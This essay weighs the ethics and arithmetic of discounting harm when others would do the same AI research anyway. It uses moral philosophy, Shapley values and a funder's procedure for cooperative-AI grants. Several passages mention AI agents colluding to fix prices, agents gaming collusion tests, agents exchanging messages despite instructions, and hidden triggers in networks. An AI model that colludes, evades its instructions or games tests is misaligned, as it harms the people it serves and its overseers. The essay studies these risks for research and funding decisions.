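A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, concludes that George should take the job, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly. The case for accepting is even stronger than the colleague's case for publishing, because George would reduce harm by taking the job, whereas the colleague claims only that the paper would add very little.

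Williams thinks this answer is wrong for George because it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Some of a person's projects are commitments he has built his life on. If George must set his opposition aside whenever a rival's plans make that the best choice, his decisions no longer come from his own convictions, and he loses his integrity. Counting George's guilt among the bad consequences of taking the job doesn't solve the problem. If taking the job is best, a utilitarian must regard the guilt as irrational and give it little or no weight, whereas George regards it as a sign that the job is wrong.

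Integrity is not always decisive, though, because what others would otherwise do can sometimes justify an act that a person would normally refuse to do. In Williams's second example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting the twentieth himself. If he refuses, soldiers will kill all twenty. Williams supposes that Jim should probably shoot, but denies that this is obvious.

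If the lab member who wants to hold the paper back objects as deeply as George does, the argument gives her a reason to stay out of the project. It gives much less guidance to the colleague, who has no such objection, or to a foundation choosing between grants.

### Small differences and no difference

Jonathan Glover takes the consequentialist's side in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay. He considers a scientist who says that if he doesn't work on chemical weapons, someone else will. Glover accepts this excuse if the scientist's choice changes nothing, but he thinks people use it far too readily.

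Sometimes one person's act makes a small but real difference. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal the lunch of one of 100 villagers. Later they have moral doubts and change their method. Each plate holds 100 beans, and each bandit now takes one bean from every plate. A villager can't notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit decides that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover answers with a principle of divisibility. If 100 such acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it.

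The principle doesn't apply where there is an absolute threshold. In an election, for example, one more vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. A capability externality is often more like the beans. If 100 papers together bring powerful AI forward by 100 days, each brings it forward by about a day, which is a real effect even if nobody would notice it. Releasing a particular method is closer to a threshold case, because once one group has published it, a second publication adds little.

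Even where a threshold has been passed, Glover advises the scientist to look for side effects. The scientist could be doing useful research elsewhere that the rival might never have pursued. Taking the job may make such work more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science. A scientist who takes the job in order to work slowly must also deceive an employer every day, and the habit may spread. But Glover admits that these effects may be too small to decide the matter for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

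Glover is less patient with people who accept that a bad thing will happen but insist that it won't happen through them. He calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle and objects that other people usually suffer for one person's refusal to take part. He also doubts that people must lose their integrity when they set a moral feeling aside. Someone revolted by animal experiments may consider what the experiments contribute to medicine and decide that the revulsion was exaggerated. This is a good reply to anyone who treats such feelings as final, but Williams asked only that people try to understand their reactions before discounting them.

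### What a group does together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. Neither X nor Y makes a difference, so if we judge each act only by its own effects, neither does wrong. Parfit finds this absurd. He proposes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which in this case is X and Y.

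He later changed his mind. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a draft that he called very rough, argues that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. X and Y together act wrongly, he now held, but if we judge by what actually happened, neither does so individually. Whether we should blame each of them depends on what he had reason to believe:

- If neither knew about the other, each expected to kill, and both are guilty of attempted murder.
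- If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so each did wrong in agreeing.
- If each was certain that the other would shoot and they had no agreement, the excuse may hold, though their motives may still deserve blame.

Petersson observes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's original argument rested mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harm. The draft can explain most of those intuitions without a special principle about groups. It is also more useful to the lab, which can ask how sure it is that others will go ahead and whether its own plans have encouraged them.

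### Five developers and a harm of 100

Suppose five developers all release the same method. One release is enough to cause 100 units of harm, and further releases add none. If any one of them had not released it, the other four would still have caused the full 100, so each developer's counterfactual impact is 0. Their individual impacts therefore add up to 0, although the total harm is 100.

For cases with several actors, Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers the Shapley value. It assigns each developer the harm it adds when the developers arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. Whoever comes first adds 100, and the rest add 0. Five developers can arrive in 120 orders, and each comes first in 24 of them, so each developer's share is 24 × 100 / 120 = 20. As the EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains, these shares always add up to the total, and agents who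 contribute equally get equal shares.

If a developer's four rivals will certainly release the method, the developer should count 0 of the 100 units of harm against its own release. If its release would also do 5 units of good, releasing makes the world 5 units better off. A developer that counted an equal share of the harm, 20 units, would hold back, and the world would lose the 5 units of good and still suffer the 100 units of harm.

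Parfit shows the same thing with a rescue. Four people are enough to save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people on her own. The four would save all the miners without her, so if she joins them, ten people die needlessly. Crediting her with an equal share of the miners, 20 lives, would make joining look better than saving the ten.

The figure of 0 misleads when the rivals have not yet decided. Suppose each release does 5 units of good, as before:

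| Developers who release | Good | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 100 | −75 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | −80 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | −95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all five developers plan to release, one withdrawing lowers the total from −75 to −80. If all five plan to hold back, one releasing alone lowers it from 0 to −95. So each developer can choose correctly given what the others do, and the total can still be −75 instead of 0. In his draft, Parfit compares this to standing on the lower of two peaks, where every step one person can take leads downhill and only the group together can reach the higher peak.

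A developer therefore has to estimate what the others will do. Releasing gains 5 for certain but loses 100 if all four others hold back, so the developer should hold back if it thinks the chance of that is above 5%. If the release did no good at all, even the slightest chance would be reason enough to hold back, as Parfit argues for cases of this kind. If the four decide independently, each must be about 47% likely to hold back for the chance that all of them do to reach 5%. But developers who reason alike don't decide independently. If the other four are considering the same argument and will all accept it or all reject it, a 5% chance that they reject it and hold back is enough to reach the threshold.

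Rivals may also respond to what one developer does. If a public refusal has a 10% chance of persuading the other four to hold back, the expected total after refusing is −72, which is better than −75. In that case the developer's impact was never 0, because its choice affected what the others did. But rivals may speed up instead, as companies sometimes do when a competitor pauses, and a refusal could then make things worse.

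### When several safety groups claim the same discount

Suppose five safety groups are each close to publishing the same method for binding promises between agents. Each tells its funder that the other four would publish within a month. With a 99% chance that others build it, a one-month lead and a ten-year horizon, each group's counterfactual share is 1.8%. If the gross harm is 100 units, the five groups' shares add up to about 9 units.

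If none of the five published, only companies would be left to build the method, and the earlier estimate put the counterfactual share for this kind of work at 48%. So the groups together add 48 units of harm, about 39 of which no group counts in its own assessment. The groups understate their joint benefit in the same way. Overstatement is also possible. When a project needs both of its funders, each can claim the whole result, which counts the impact twice, according to a warning on the EA Forum.

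To avoid the gap, the groups should count as "someone else" only those who would go ahead whatever the safety groups decided. A funder that supports all five can assess them together, as with the ten labs earlier, but funders of different groups would have to compare their plans. A Shapley division would assign each group 9.6 units, which may be a fair way to divide responsibility afterwards. But it is a poor guide to what the fifth group should do if the other four have already published, because holding back would then prevent almost nothing.

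Before anyone publishes, the groups could make what Parfit calls a joint conditional agreement. Each promises to hold the method back if all the others promise the same, so nobody gives anything up unless everyone joins. He notes that this works only among people who can trust each other, and that large groups will seldom all agree. Five safety groups that share a few funders have a much better chance of reaching such an agreement than dozens of competing companies.

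The agreement would prevent at most 48 of the 100 units of harm, because companies may still build the method. It would also give up the benefit that depends on the groups. If the groups account for the same share of the benefit as of the harm, the agreement is worth making only when the method's gross harm exceeds its gross benefit. The groups might do better with a narrower agreement, such as publishing only designs that need both sides' consent.

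When such an agreement is possible, publicly invoking the discount can itself do harm. If a group announces that it will publish because the others surely will, the others become more likely to publish, much as X's agreement to shoot made Y more likely to shoot.

### Adding harm and being complicit

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that others commit, and a person can be complicit without adding to the harm. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen discusses politicians who defend selling weapons to oppressive regimes by claiming that the victims are no worse off than they would have been without the sale. He calls this the inconsequence argument and replies that such sales often do make the victims worse off. His reply is about added harm, whereas someone who objects to complicity would oppose the sale even if it left the victims no worse off.

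A researcher who helps a cartel train its agents to fix prices is complicit even if an equally able replacement is waiting. A lab can also add harm without being complicit, for example if its careful paper helps an extortionist in a way nobody could have foreseen. The fact that others would have done the same work should therefore lower the estimate of how much harm someone added, but it can't by itself clear them of complicity.

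A 1984 case of Parfit's suggests a partial test. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly, and Y does it. Parfit holds X alone responsible, because Y would not have killed anyone if X hadn't used the poison. A lab that publishes a safer method only because companies are about to release a worse one is in a position like Y's. If the lab had always meant to publish, and mentions the companies only when someone objects, it is more like the second gunman.

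For most of the lab's work, complicity is a minor concern, because helping agents reach deals is not wrong in itself and most users will do nothing wrong with it. Complicity matters more when the expected use is wrong, for instance if a government wants agents that can extort money from a weaker neighbour. A researcher may reasonably refuse that job even if a replacement would do just as much damage, and a funder may refuse to pay for such work however likely it is that someone else would.

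## How would a funder apply the discount to a particular project?

Suppose three research teams each ask a foundation for $300,000. One wants to train an agent that wins better prices for its owner. Another wants to publish a benchmark for teams of agents that share one goal. The third wants to develop a test for collusion between agents with different owners. All three admit their work could do harm but say companies are building similar things anyway. The foundation has to check separately for each project whether companies really are.

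### What funders already ask

The five criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* are impact, tractability, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. For neglectedness, reviewers ask whether others would soon do similar work without the grant. For risk, they ask whether the project might have harmful consequences, such as contributing to more dangerous systems, and whether the applicants manage those risks appropriately.

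Reviewers therefore make a rough counterfactual estimate, but only to decide whether the benefit is worth paying for. The criteria don't require them to estimate how much of the harm would happen anyway. This rule is cautious and makes little difference to a project that nobody else would do. It can mislead reviewers when a project's useful part is rare and its harmful part is common, because they would count harm that companies were about to cause anyway.

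The Cooperative AI Foundation gives more detailed advice on what the harm might be. In its call for research on capabilities, it warns that many of them are dual-use and invites applicants to assess whether a given capability helps or harms cooperation overall. For propensities, it asks whether a tendency survives further training. This affects the gross benefit B, because a company may retrain a friendly agent to earn more. The foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines* also require applicants to make clear that they expect the overall impact to be positive. None of this guidance requires an estimate of s_B or s_C.

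Research funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation may give reviewers better estimates of gross harm. The foundation (2025) reports a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, who is developing ways to measure the abilities behind coercion.

The 2026 joint call deals with harm differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists eight considerations for reviewers, including whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, but no separate criterion for harm. Instead, its *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, including more capable of cooperating in general, unless the work has a clear safety motivation. A project whose main contribution is a system that performs better at a task is out of scope "regardless of framing". Under these rules, an applicant who argued that companies would soon build the same method would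 only weaken the application.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet is a 15-item questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own work. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and name one way it could hasten capabilities or extreme risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe only one item as a question about counterfactual impact. That item is about whether AI could ever greatly outperform humans at the task, so that researchers notice when a future system might make their work obsolete. It doesn't cover what another lab or company would do next year.

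Hendrycks and Mazeika nevertheless apply the discount themselves in one of their sample sheets. The sheet covers a paper they wrote with others, which introduced 25 text adventure games that record whether an agent behaves morally. To run the experiments quickly, the researchers modified a software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that this contributed to general capabilities research, but they left the box for such contributions unchecked because other tools already offered similar speed-ups, so "the marginal impact was low".

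That is a good use of the argument, because an existing tool is much stronger evidence than a forecast that companies will build one. But the sheet contains no matching estimate of whether someone else would soon have built the games. Another sample sheet covers a method for finding triggers that an attacker has hidden in a neural network. It includes the worry that reliable detection would make armed forces trust AI more, which is close to the harm from legitimisation.

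### A procedure

A funder could combine these questions with the two shares in six steps:

1. **Name the exact output.** "Better negotiation between agents" is too vague. The output might be a paper, the code, a trained model, a set of test cases or some combination of them.
2. **Identify who else would produce it, and when.** Include companies, other charities and the applicants themselves, who may find the money elsewhere.
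3. **Estimate s_B and s_C separately.** Start with equal shares and require a specific reason for any difference.
4. **Add legitimisation as a separate cost, L.** Count only the harm that the team's or funder's reputation adds, and leave that harm out of C.
5. **Compare the result with the best alternative use of the money.**
6. **Look for a better version of the project.** The team might narrow its scope, change what it measures or publish in stages.

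The estimate of net impact is then

s_B × B − s_C × C − L.

The first step matters because a rating of the whole field may not fit a particular project. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave cooperative AI rough ratings of highly important, highly neglected and hard to make progress on. The price agent and the collusion tests both belong to that field, but companies are eager to pay only for the price agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation already advises applicants with several ideas to submit them as separate proposals, which also stops a commercial method from getting funded because it was bundled with a neglected test.

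L needs no further discount if the funder has already allowed for other respected people who would have lent their names. L can be negative if the team's reputation mainly makes a demand for safety rules respectable, as long as the funder doesn't also count that effect in B.

The alternative use of the money depends on how many good proposals the funder has. The Cooperative AI Foundation spent less than half of its 2024 grant budget because it received too few, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. A funder in that position that turns down a mediocre project can probably fund a better one next year. A donor who could also support other kinds of AI safety should include them in the comparison. *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions*, a LessWrong post, offers a simple quantitative model for weighing work that makes AI systems more likely to share our values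 against work that helps them cooperate.

### Three projects with illustrative numbers

All the inputs in this table are invented to show how the procedure works. A real assessment would have to justify each one.

| | Price agent | Team benchmark | Collusion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross benefit, B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gross harm, C | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Benefit share, s_B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Harm share, s_C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
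| Added benefit | 0.15 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Added harm | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Net impact before L | −0.10 | 0 | +1.8 |

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the new net impact. Halving B or C has the same effect as halving its share.

| Change | Price agent | Team benchmark | Collusion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0 | +1.8 |
| Halve s_B | −0.175 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Raise s_B by half | −0.025 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
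| Halve s_C | +0.025 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Double s_C | −0.35 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Set L at 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.2 | +1.6 |

For the price agent, both shares are 0.05 because companies are likely to supply such agents soon. This is below the earlier estimate of about 0.07 to 0.17 for such agents, so it favors the applicants' excuse. With both shares at 0.17, the project would do 0.34 units of net harm instead of 0.10.

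A small change in the estimates could reverse the sign of the result. If s_C were 0.025 and s_B stayed at 0.05, the project would do slightly more good than harm, and nobody can estimate a share that precisely. The funder can still decide against the project because its benefit share is so low. Even if it did no harm, it would add only 0.15 units of benefit, a twelfth of the collusion tests' net impact for the same $300,000. Legitimisation weakens the case further, because a safety charity's support might reassure hesitant buyers.

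The funder could suggest a different project to this team. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation observes that companies have strong financial reasons to build agents with certain properties, and that governments may not be able to regulate those properties. It may then be useful to study how to reduce the risks once companies deploy such agents. For example, the team could study how a small supplier's cheap agent can protect itself against a tougher buyer agent, instead of training the buyer agent.

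The **team benchmark** has a higher s_B than the price agent because companies have private tests to guide their work on teams of agents but less reason to publish a test that outsiders can use. Its harm share is somewhat lower than its benefit share, assuming most of the dangerous gains in teamwork would come from the companies' private work.

The added benefit and added harm are both 1.2, so any small change in either makes the net impact positive or negative. The harm share, s_C, deserves the most attention because C is larger than B. An error of 0.1 in s_C changes the net impact by 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the same error in s_B. The funder should therefore ask whether companies would use the public benchmark to train their agents or only to report a score. L is probably small for teams of agents, but even an L of 0.05 makes this project harmful on balance.

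A funder with any better use for $300,000 should reject the benchmark even if L is zero. The Cooperative AI Foundation would probably reject it before estimating anything. The foundation says in its *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* that it does not expect to fund work on fully cooperative settings, or work in which agents share rewards. It explains elsewhere that it considers failures between agents with different objectives the most important.

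Sellers won't pay for collusion tests, though a marketplace or another charity might. If there is an even chance that others would build a comparable test within ten years, and they would finish on average two years after the lab, the benefit share is 0.6. The tests could also do harm, for instance if sellers trained their agents to pass them while still fixing prices.

The funder doesn't need to estimate s_C precisely in this case, because the net impact would be +0.4 even if s_C were 1, meaning that none of the harm would have happened without the lab. The project stops doing good only if s_B falls to 0.15, B falls to 1 or L rises to 1.8. The decision therefore depends on whether anyone with power over sellers will use the tests, since B could easily fall to 1 if nobody does.

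Changing one input at a time can also make a project look safer than it is. If s_B and B are both half as large as the lab hopes, the added benefit falls from 2.4 to 0.6, which only equals the added harm. The lab could easily set both too high, since a lab that overrates its idea may overestimate how much people need it and underestimate how many others have thought of it.

Another funder might support the same team. According to its *Request for Proposals*, the non-profit Foresight Institute has already funded methods for detecting collusion among large populations of agents from limited observations of their actions. If there is an even chance that the institute would pay for the lab's project immediately, the grant causes only half of the project's net impact, or +0.9. The grant may then do further good by freeing the institute's money for something else. The 2026 joint call also lists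 the detection of collusion among its topics, so a funder should ask what its other grantees are doing before it accepts an s_B of 0.6.

### Changing a project instead of rejecting it

The team benchmark could improve if it stopped measuring how much work a team completes and only tested whether agents stay within their instructions. One test might check whether agents told to work separately start exchanging messages, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. If the narrower scope reduces B from 4 to 3 and C from 6 to 2 while the shares stay the same, the net impact rises from 0 to +0.5.

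A different metric helps only if companies would otherwise neglect it. Yadav and colleagues separated agents' ability to do a task from their willingness to share information. A benchmark that counted withheld information would probably be less dangerous than one that counted finished tasks, because it would reward general capability less. But a company has good reason to run such a test on its own agents, which makes the benchmark less necessary. If B is 3 and C is 2 as before, but s_B falls to 0.1, the net impact is −0.1.

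The team could instead study agents with different owners. It would then need to show what its work adds to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language model agents and mechanisms that sustain cooperation in social dilemmas. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* already requires applicants to justify building a new benchmark instead of extending an old one, and to explain why AI progress won't soon bring every score close to the maximum. The answers help a funder estimate s_B and how long the benefit will last. The guidelines contain no question about whether a benchmark could speed up dangerous capabilities, although the Foresight Institute describes one of its grants, for social game environments, as meant to enable both safety and capabilities research.

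Staged publication suits the collusion tests better. The lab could publish its method and results but keep some of the simulated markets private, so that sellers can't train their agents to pass. If this lowered C from 2 to 1, it would prevent 0.3 units of added harm. It would be worth doing as long as making the tests harder for outsiders to check reduced the gross benefit by less than 0.5 units, because 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.3.

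Funders can release money in stages too. In the 2026 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation says that Schmidt Sciences funds large projects through a series of one-year grants and decides on later years partly by progress. At each renewal, the funder could also update the shares. If a marketplace announced its own collusion test during the first year, the lab might do more good by checking that test than by finishing a competing one.

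### Evidence for the inputs

Product roadmaps, release notes and job advertisements can help a funder estimate *p*, the probability that others would build the same thing, and *D*, the lead over them. They are more useful when they describe the same output as the project. A company's plan to release a purchasing agent supports a low share for the price agent, but it is almost no evidence about collusion tests. Plans also change, so a funder shouldn't treat an announced date as certain. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

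The time until another team independently finds the same result is more direct evidence of *D*, but it is hard to observe because other teams can read the paper once it is out. The clearest cases are those where two teams had nearly finished before either published. If a second team posts the same method three weeks after the first and can show that it started months earlier, the first team's lead was probably a matter of weeks. If no other team posts the method for a long time after publication, that is much weaker evidence of how long the lead was.

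Adoption by companies is better evidence about B and C than about the shares. If marketplaces start to use the collusion tests, the estimate of B should rise. If companies copy the price agent within a month, its gross harm is probably larger than the funder assumed. But as with RLHF, widespread use after publication doesn't show when companies would have built the tests or the agent themselves.

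A funder's best evidence may be the proposals it rejected. Suppose it turns down 20 good proposals and finds two years later that the applicants or someone else went ahead with 12 of the projects. That suggests roughly a 60% chance that similar work would happen within two years without the funder's grant. The figure for projects it funds may be higher, because the strongest applicants could most easily have found other money. A large majority of the Cooperative AI Foundation's applications in 2024 were out of scope, so it would need several years to collect enough comparable cases.

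### Who should estimate the shares?

An applicant's project looks better when the benefit share is high and the harm share is low. For the team benchmark, an applicant who honestly believed s_B was 0.4 and s_C was 0.1 would report a net impact of +1.0 instead of 0. Each figure differs from the funder's by only 0.1, and a reviewer could hardly call either absurd. An outsider should therefore estimate both shares, using facts the applicants supply, such as which teams work on the same problem and what they have published.

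Outsiders also have weaknesses. Someone who builds agents at a large company knows its plans better than an academic does, but may have to keep them secret, and the company may benefit from research it doesn't pay for. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation relied on outside advisers to recommend which projects to fund. It later explained that advising was understandably not their top professional priority, that different people took part in each round, and that nobody was directly accountable for the decisions. For 2025 it moved final recommendations to its own staff, while advisers still reviewed the shortlist and could make independent recommendations.

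That division of work would suit the discount. Outsiders can estimate *p* and *D* for the useful and harmful parts of a project, and staff can calculate the shares and remain responsible for the decision. But staff may prefer optimistic numbers, especially at a foundation that has struggled to spend its budget. To limit this, the funder could ask two outsiders for estimates before either sees the applicants' figures or the other's. If one puts s_C for the collusion tests at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, the net impact is positive either way (+2.0 or +0.8), so the funder can go ahead without resolving the disagreement. The same two estimates give 0 and −3.6 for the team benchmark, so the outsiders should explain what they expect companies to do and why.

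The funder should also record these forecasts and check them against what happens to the proposals it rejects. If outsiders gave each of ten rejected projects a 50% chance of appearing elsewhere within two years, and nine appeared, the funder should apply larger discounts to both benefits and harms in the next round.
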